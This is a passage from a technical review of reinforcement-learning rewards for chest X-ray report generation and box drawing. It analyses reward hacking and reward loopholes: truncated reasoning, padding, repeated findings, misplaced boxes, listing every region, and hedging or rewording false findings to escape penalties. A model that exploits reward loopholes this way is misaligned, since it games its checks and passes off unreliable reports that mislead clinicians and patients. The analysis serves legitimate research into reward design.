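A more direct fix is to penalize brevity. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained a model to write out its reasoning and then list abnormalities. The main reward measured only how well the list matched the reference labels. The model quickly learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, skipping normal observations about the airways, bones and heart.

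Unlike RadVLM, which shortened the text that its reward measured, this model shortened text that its reward did not measure. The label score did not favor brevity, but Myronenko and colleagues note that many reinforcement-learning setups implicitly favor short answers, and the label score did nothing to counter that tendency.

They added a penalty for answers under 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). For an answer of length L, it is:

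penalty = min(0, (L − 400)/400)

The penalty for short answers can outweigh accuracy. A 300-token answer loses 0.25, and a 100-token answer loses 0.75. A perfect list earns 1, so a 100-token answer with every label right scores 0.25 in total, less than the 0.50 for a 400-token answer whose list only half matches.

The penalty also measures only length, so a model could avoid it by adding filler or safe statements about normal findings. Myronenko and colleagues found that useful reasoning usually took 600 to 700 tokens, but the penalty doesn't encourage a model to go beyond 400. A fixed minimum would be harder to justify for ordinary reports, because a good report on a healthy chest can be very short. Comparing the draft's length with the reference's would at least allow for that.

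### Adding a wording score later

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* describes a model trained first on a single clinical reward, CheXbert F1. In a second phase, the reward also included BLEU-2, weighted at 0.25, which measures matching words and word pairs.

| Training | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 0.385 | 0.094 |
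| CheXbert F1 reward | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Both rewards from the start | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| CheXbert F1 first, then both | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The clinical reward alone halved the overlap with radiologists' wording, and adding BLEU-2 later restored it without lowering clinical accuracy. The developers conclude that mixing the rewards from the start makes the model less accurate in order to match style, but the F1 difference of 0.006 is too small to show that. The gain in wording overlap from the two-phase order is more convincing, though BLEU-4 ended up only slightly above its level before reinforcement learning.

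Unlike the RadGraph-F1 reward, the CheXbert reward made the model report more. Recall rose from 0.386 to 0.617 and precision from 0.441 to 0.486. A narrow clinical reward therefore doesn't always lead to omissions. But Guo and colleagues found that training on a similar label score repeatedly collapsed early, which they attribute to large swings in the score between drafts of the same report. The outcome depends on the training setup as well as the reward.

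The full method selects a fifth of the training cases and gives extra weight to words that influence CheXbert's labels. Compared with plain GRPO on the same amount of data, it raised CheXbert F1 from 0.502 to 0.516 but lowered two scores outside the reward, GREEN (from 0.278 to 0.258) and RadGraph-F1 (from 0.262 to 0.231). This could be a mild case of the model fitting CheXbert rather than the findings. With all the training data, however, the extra weighting raised all three scores.

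### A box reward that helped

Gundersen and colleagues also used GRPO to train RadVLM to draw boxes, in runs separate from the report training. The prompt names a structure or finding, and the model answers with one or more boxes. The reward, soft-F1, pairs predicted and reference boxes one to one. Each pair earns credit equal to its IoU, and unpaired boxes count as errors.

If soft-F1 follows Panoptic Quality, one of the measures that inspired it, the formula is:

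soft-F1 = 2 × (sum of the pairs' IoUs) / (predicted boxes + reference boxes)

With one predicted box and one reference box, this reward equals the IoU, so an oversized box scores the same as under Jing and colleagues' location reward. Adding a wrong box to an exact one lowers the reward from 1 to 0.67, whereas MedMO's default reward stays at 1. Boxing only one of two effusions also gets 0.67, although that answer can pass RadFact's overlap test in both directions.

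The model can still gain by hedging, though less than under MedMO's reward. If it isn't sure whether a finding is on the left or the right, boxing both sides always earns 0.67. Choosing one side earns more on average only if the model is over 67% sure of it.

The evaluation used mean average precision, which counts a box as correct if its IoU with an unmatched reference box exceeds 0.5. Scores rose on all four tests:

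| Test | RadVLM before | RadVLM after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical regions (Chest ImaGenome) | 82.1 | 84.5 | 11.1 | 79.0 |
| Abnormalities (VinDr-CXR) | 44.2 | 45.9 | 5.1 | 36.0 |
| Phrases (MS-CXR) | 84.6 | 87.9 | 19.0 | 79.4 |
| Phrases (PadChest-GR) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 10.7 | 55.3 |

RadVLM's gains are modest because it had already learned from reference boxes. Qwen3-VL had no such chest X-ray training, and the reward alone brought it close to RadVLM's starting level on three of the four tests.

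Very large boxes can't explain these results, because they would fail the IoU threshold. The scores are weaker evidence than a radiologist's review, because they don't show whether boxes grew or shrank by smaller amounts, and because the metric and the reward both depend on IoU. But the reward leaves few easy ways to score well, because only an exact box gets the full reward for a finding with one clear location.

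The prompt also tells the model what to look for. The box runs therefore don't test whether a model would draw a convincing box for a finding that isn't there, or drop a difficult finding from its report to avoid boxing it.

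## Rewarding correct regions and correct findings separately

In Gundersen and colleagues' box training, the prompt named what to look for. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) trained a model that chooses its own regions of the X-ray, boxes and describes each one, and then writes a report. They rewarded both the boxes and the descriptions, and tried each reward alone. With only the location reward, the model drew good boxes but wrote identical findings for different regions. With only the findings reward, a description could earn credit even if its box was in the wrong place.

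### Regions first, then the report

The model first lists anatomical regions, giving each one's name, a box around it and a short description of what the X-ray shows there. It then writes a report that is meant to summarize the list. In one published example, the list describes fluid on the left and right separately, and the report combines the two as "bilateral pleural effusions".

Musinguzi and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same general model that Gundersen and colleagues used for RadVLM. They trained it on 120,000 X-rays with reports, then on 13,000 examples that also had region lists. Finally, they ran GRPO on 74,000 examples, with eight answers per X-ray.

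The region lists come from Chest ImaGenome, which also supplied UR²-MLLM's boxes. Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021) built the dataset mostly automatically from MIMIC-CXR and describe it in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*. One program located up to 29 anatomical regions on each X-ray, and another linked the sentences of the radiologist's report to the regions they describe. An average report mentions about seven regions.

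### The gated reward

An answer gets no reward unless it has the required format, including a box for every region it lists. The location reward is the average IoU between the model's boxes and the reference boxes, matched by region name. A reference region that the model leaves out counts as zero. The findings reward is the RadGraph-F1 between the model's descriptions and those in the reference.

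The findings reward depends on a gate: the model receives it only where its box has an IoU above 0.25. For one region, the reward is:

reward = IoU + RadGraph-F1, if IoU > 0.25

reward = IoU, otherwise

The formula in the paper doesn't specify whether the gate applies to each region or to the average IoU, but the accompanying text describes it region by region. On that reading, these are the rewards for different entries when the reference description is "right lower zone opacity":

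| Entry for the right lower lung zone | Location | Findings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good box (IoU 0.80), correct description | 0.80 | 1 | 1.80 |
| Good box (IoU 0.80), "heart size normal" | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Poor box (IoU 0.26), correct description | 0.26 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Slightly worse box (IoU 0.24), correct description | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| No entry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with the correct description gains 1.02 by improving its box from 0.24 to 0.26, and only 0.74 more by making the box perfect. The gate therefore rewards finding a rough location more than refining it.

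The formula does not penalize extra regions. If the reference lists seven regions and the model lists twenty, only the seven matching entries affect the location reward. A model could list every region it knows to avoid missing any, up to the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. If the findings reward is also calculated only over the reference regions, a false finding in an extra region is not penalized either.

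A reward for the final report could discourage such false findings if they carried over into it. Musinguzi and colleagues say their full method rewards both the report and the list, but their formula has no term for the report.

### Good boxes with repeated findings

When Musinguzi and colleagues rewarded location alone, the model located the regions correctly but reported the same findings for different regions. In the four-sentence example, a model rewarded this way could write "small left pleural effusion" beside the left lung, the right lower zone and the heart, and still get the full reward if all three boxes were exact.

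They interpret this as reward hacking, but a better explanation may be that the descriptions got worse because nothing rewarded them. Repeating a finding doesn't raise a reward that depends only on boxes, and correct descriptions would have earned just as much. Similarly, Myronenko and colleagues' model shortened its reasoning when the reward covered only its final list of abnormalities. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model should limit this kind of drift but doesn't prevent it.

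Some repetition is also correct. Chest ImaGenome lists each sentence under every region the sentence describes, so "no pneumothorax" can appear under both lungs. Musinguzi and colleagues don't report how often findings repeat in the references, or in the model's answers before and after training. Their observation shows that good boxes can come with poor descriptions, but it doesn't show how common the problem was or how much of it GRPO caused.

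### Correct findings with misplaced boxes

Without the location reward and the gate, only the region's name links a description to the reference. An entry named "right lower lung zone" with the description "opacity" gets full credit even if its box is on the left lung. A radiologist checking that box would see the wrong part of the image and might reject a correct finding.

Musinguzi and colleagues list this as a second form of reward hacking and suggest that the reward for correct findings reinforced wrong links between text and image. The reward's design allows this loophole, but the evidence that the model used it is indirect, because they inferred it from the model's lower scores rather than from a count of misplaced boxes.

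The scores come from a smaller experiment that ran GRPO on a quarter of the training data and tested the final reports on validation data. Like BLEU-4, METEOR measures overlap in wording, but it also counts some synonyms as matches.

| Reward | RadGraph-F1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.18 | 5.36 | 28.85 | 55.22 |
| Location only | 20.68 | 6.63 | 28.46 | 52.30 |
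| Findings only | 20.27 | 4.69 | 26.87 | 54.27 |
| Both, with the gate at 0.25 | 23.73 | 7.89 | 32.25 | 55.25 |

The full reward did best on every measure, though its lead over no reward in BERTScore is negligible. The table only weakly supports Musinguzi and colleagues' conclusion that location plays the dominant role, which they base on the location-only run being competitive with the full reward. The location-only run was three points behind the full reward on RadGraph-F1 and scored lower than no reward on three of the four measures. The findings-only run scored lower than no reward on all four.

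It isn't clear what "neither" means here. If the run had no reward at all, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce and the model would not change during this stage. The run may instead have kept a reward for the final report.

The three lower RadGraph-F1 scores differ by at most 0.91 points, and each row appears to be one training run, so another run might put them in a different order. The paper's main results include a spread over three random seeds, but it reports the same kind of spread for models that the researchers ran without training. The seeds therefore probably varied how the models sampled text, not how they trained. The 2.55-point gain from using both rewards rather than neither is less likely to be due to chance, but it also needs repeating.

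### How strict the gate should be

Musinguzi and colleagues tried three thresholds for the gate, again with a quarter of the data:

| IoU threshold | RadGraph-F1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.27 | 4.69 | 26.87 | 54.27 |
| 0.25 | 23.73 | 7.89 | 32.25 | 55.25 |
| 0.5 | 20.21 | 4.98 | 27.62 | 54.74 |

Musinguzi and colleagues attribute the poor result at an IoU threshold of 0.5 to fewer answers earning the findings reward, especially early in training, which made learning less stable. This is plausible, because if few answers pass the gate, the model is trained mostly on location, and the RadGraph-F1 of 20.21 is close to the 20.68 of the location-only run. Yang and colleagues saw a similar problem with a fixed threshold and got better results by starting low and raising it as the model improved. That might work here too, but Musinguzi and colleagues didn't test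 it. They also don't report how many boxes had an IoU between 0.25 and 0.5. If there were few, the stricter gate would have changed few rewards, and the drop would need another explanation.

A more serious problem is that the row for a threshold of 0 matches the findings-only row in the earlier table to two decimal places on all four measures shown and on ROUGE-L. These should be different experiments, because a run with a threshold of 0 still has the location reward and requires some overlap before it rewards findings. Two separate runs would almost certainly not match this closely, so the two tables probably report the same run under different descriptions.

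One of the paper's two conclusions probably has no experiment supporting it, and which one depends on whether the run used only the findings reward or set the threshold to 0. If it used only the findings reward, nobody tested adding the location and findings rewards without a meaningful gate, so the experiments would show that the two rewards work better together but not that the gate helps. If it set the threshold to 0, nobody tested the findings reward alone, and the scores offered as evidence for misplaced boxes come from a model that was also rewarded for location.

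### Gains outside the reward

With all the training data, GRPO raised RadGraph-F1 on the MIMIC-CXR test set from 20.4 to 27.9. RadGraph-F1 is the paper's main measure of factual accuracy, but it is also part of the reward.

METEOR also rose from 26.1 to 32.5, BERTScore from 54.2 to 56.3 and BLEU-2 from 14.9 to 23.4. BLEU-2 penalizes reports that are shorter than the reference, so the model probably didn't start writing very short reports, as RadVLM did with a RadGraph-F1 reward. But these scores all measure similarity in wording. Musinguzi and colleagues didn't use CheXbert or GREEN, and no radiologists rated the reports. They write that a qualitative review found fewer omissions and fewer invented findings, but give no numbers.

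The comparison with other models has the same weakness. The model scores 27.9 on RadGraph-F1, compared with 26.7 for UniRG-CXR and 25.7 for RadVLM after GRPO, but RadVLM scores higher on ROUGE-L and BERTScore. Neither model's weights were public, so Musinguzi and colleagues trained their own versions from the published descriptions.

They also compared rewards for the two parts of the answer:

| Part of the answer rewarded | RadGraph-F1 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
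|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | 21.0 | 23.1 | 26.2 |
| Region list | 23.2 | 33.5 | 25.5 |
| Both | 27.9 | 32.5 | 26.8 |

Rewarding the region list improved the final report's RadGraph-F1 more than rewarding the report itself. This may be because the model earns credit for each region, which gives it more detailed feedback. But when only the list was rewarded, the model tended to copy entries into the report one at a time. For example, it would write separate sentences about a left effusion and a right effusion, where a radiologist would write "bilateral". Rewarding the report as well corrected this.

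Better reports still don't show that the model relies on its region list. In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reliance more directly on a different medical model, which writes out its reasoning before drawing a box. The average IoU fell by 2.9 points when they made the model answer without reasoning, and by 12.2 points when they replaced its reasoning with text from an unrelated task. The unrelated text may simply have confused the model, but the result shows that its boxes depend on the text before them. A similar test for reports would swap the findings of two regions in the list and check whether the report changes accordingly.

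### Boxes around normal anatomy

As in UR²-MLLM's training, the reference boxes mark anatomical regions, not abnormalities. A model can therefore earn the full location reward on a sick patient's X-ray without detecting any abnormality.

The position of such a region is also largely predictable. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the box around a right upper lung zone is 63 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A box of the same size can be shifted sideways by just under 60% of its width, about 38 pixels or a sixth of the image's width, and still have an IoU above 0.25. A box placed at the region's average position would probably pass the gate on many X-rays.

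For comparison, *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (2021) reports an average IoU of about 0.92 between the boxes that different radiologists drew around the heart and lungs. Agreement on smaller regions would be lower, but a threshold of 0.25 is still very loose for normal anatomy.

This also makes the large difference between thresholds of 0 and 0.25 surprising. A model rewarded for location should pass both thresholds most of the time, so the two runs should receive similar rewards. The difference would make more sense if the run labeled 0 had no location reward, which is another reason to suspect it was the findings-only run.

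A baseline that places boxes without using the image could show how much a model's boxes depend on the image. *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026), a study outside medicine, compares its models with boxes placed at random, at the center of the image and at the average position in the dataset. Musinguzi and colleagues report no such comparison. They write that the location reward rose substantially during training, but they don't give the IoU before or after.

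Errors in the reference descriptions can also distort the findings reward. When Wu and colleagues had clinicians check 500 reports, about 94% of the links their software had made between regions and findings were correct. Most of the false links had the wrong side, often because the report named the side in a different sentence. In those cases, the reward can penalize a model for putting an opacity in the correct lung.

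Musinguzi and colleagues argue that the region list makes reports easier to audit, since a reader can trace each statement to a region. This helps catch findings reported on the wrong side. But a box around the whole lower zone doesn't show where in the zone the opacity is, or whether there is one. Checking either would require a reward that uses boxes around the abnormalities themselves, like those in PadChest-GR.

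### An overlap reward that made one task worse

Dukre and colleagues tested an overlap-based reward in a different setting. Their model, MedChain-R1, receives several medical images and a question, and must draw a box around the answer in the correct image. The eight tasks include finding what changed between two scans and tracking a structure across slices. In the concept grounding task, the model receives a cropped image of a finding, such as a lung nodule, and must locate it in a full scan.

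They first trained the model on written explanations and then used GRPO with a reward for IoU and correct formatting. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the average IoU rose on six of the eight tasks, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. On concept grounding, it fell by 4.55 points, from 70.64 to 66.09. The overall gain was only 0.37 points.

One explanation they offer is that IoU rewards overlap even if the model hasn't recognized the right structure. The reward does have this weakness, but the weakness doesn't explain the result very well. If the model had learned to overlap the target without recognizing it, its IoU on concept grounding should have risen or stayed the same. Instead, it fell, even though the model was trained to raise it. This looks less like gaming than a side effect of training on eight tasks at once, where improving on some tasks made the model worse at another.

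The drop also didn't recur in the 9-billion-parameter version. Its IoU on concept grounding changed by +0.17 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.84 to 1.17. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference might be due to model size or chance. A technical mistake can also look like an effect of training. In earlier trials, scores seemed to fall by 3 to 5 points after GRPO, until Dukre and colleagues discovered that the exported model was processing images at a lower resolution.

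In report generation, too, an average over many findings can rise while the model gets worse at one of them, so developers need to check each type of finding separately.

### Separate rewards for correct, missed and false findings

Musinguzi and colleagues use the same formula for every region in the reference. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation with Evidence-aware Rewards* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a different rule for each kind of error. Its method, ESC-RL, uses CheXbert to label the diseases in the draft and the reference, and a separate vision-language model to produce a heat map for each disease from the X-ray and the report's text. It doesn't ask the report generator to draw boxes.

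| Disease | What the reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Correct: in both reports | High overlap between the two heat maps |
| Missed: only in the reference | A small difference between the two heat maps at every point |
| False: only in the draft | A weak heat map for the draft |

This could catch the misplaced opacity in the four-sentence example, which CheXbert's labels alone miss. If the heat maps respond to "left" and "right", they will overlap poorly and the reward will fall.

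The choice of rule made a large difference. RadGraph-F1 was 0.279 for the starting model and 0.304 for the full method, but only 0.264 when Zhou and colleagues used point-by-point differences for both correct and missed findings, and 0.254 when they used overlap for both. They argue that background fills most of each heat map, so it dominates a point-by-point comparison and blurs the edges of correct findings, and that overlap is unstable when the map for a missed finding is weak.

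The heat-map reward accounts for only part of the full method's gain. Added to the starting model by itself, it raised RadGraph-F1 from 0.279 to 0.285 and GREEN from 0.344 to 0.358. The full method, which also uses another reward and a step that filters and combines four drafts, reached a GREEN of 0.394. The CheXbert results are hard to interpret because the starting model's F1 is 0.592 in one table and 0.514 in another.

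ESC-RL's reward also has loopholes. The X-ray and the heat-map model are fixed, so the report generator can change a heat map only by changing the report's wording. A good match shows that the text produces the right map in a separate model, but not that the generator used the right part of the X-ray. The generator can reduce the penalty for a false finding by wording it so that it produces a weak map, even though the finding is still false.

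Hedging may avoid that penalty. Zhou and colleagues leave out diseases that CheXbert labels "uncertain" when they sort findings into the three groups. If the draft states "pneumonia" and the reference doesn't mention it, the reward treats it as a false finding. If the draft instead says "possible pneumonia" and CheXbert labels it uncertain, the finding belongs to no group and carries no penalty. This follows from the sorting rule, but Zhou and colleagues don't report whether their model hedged more after training.
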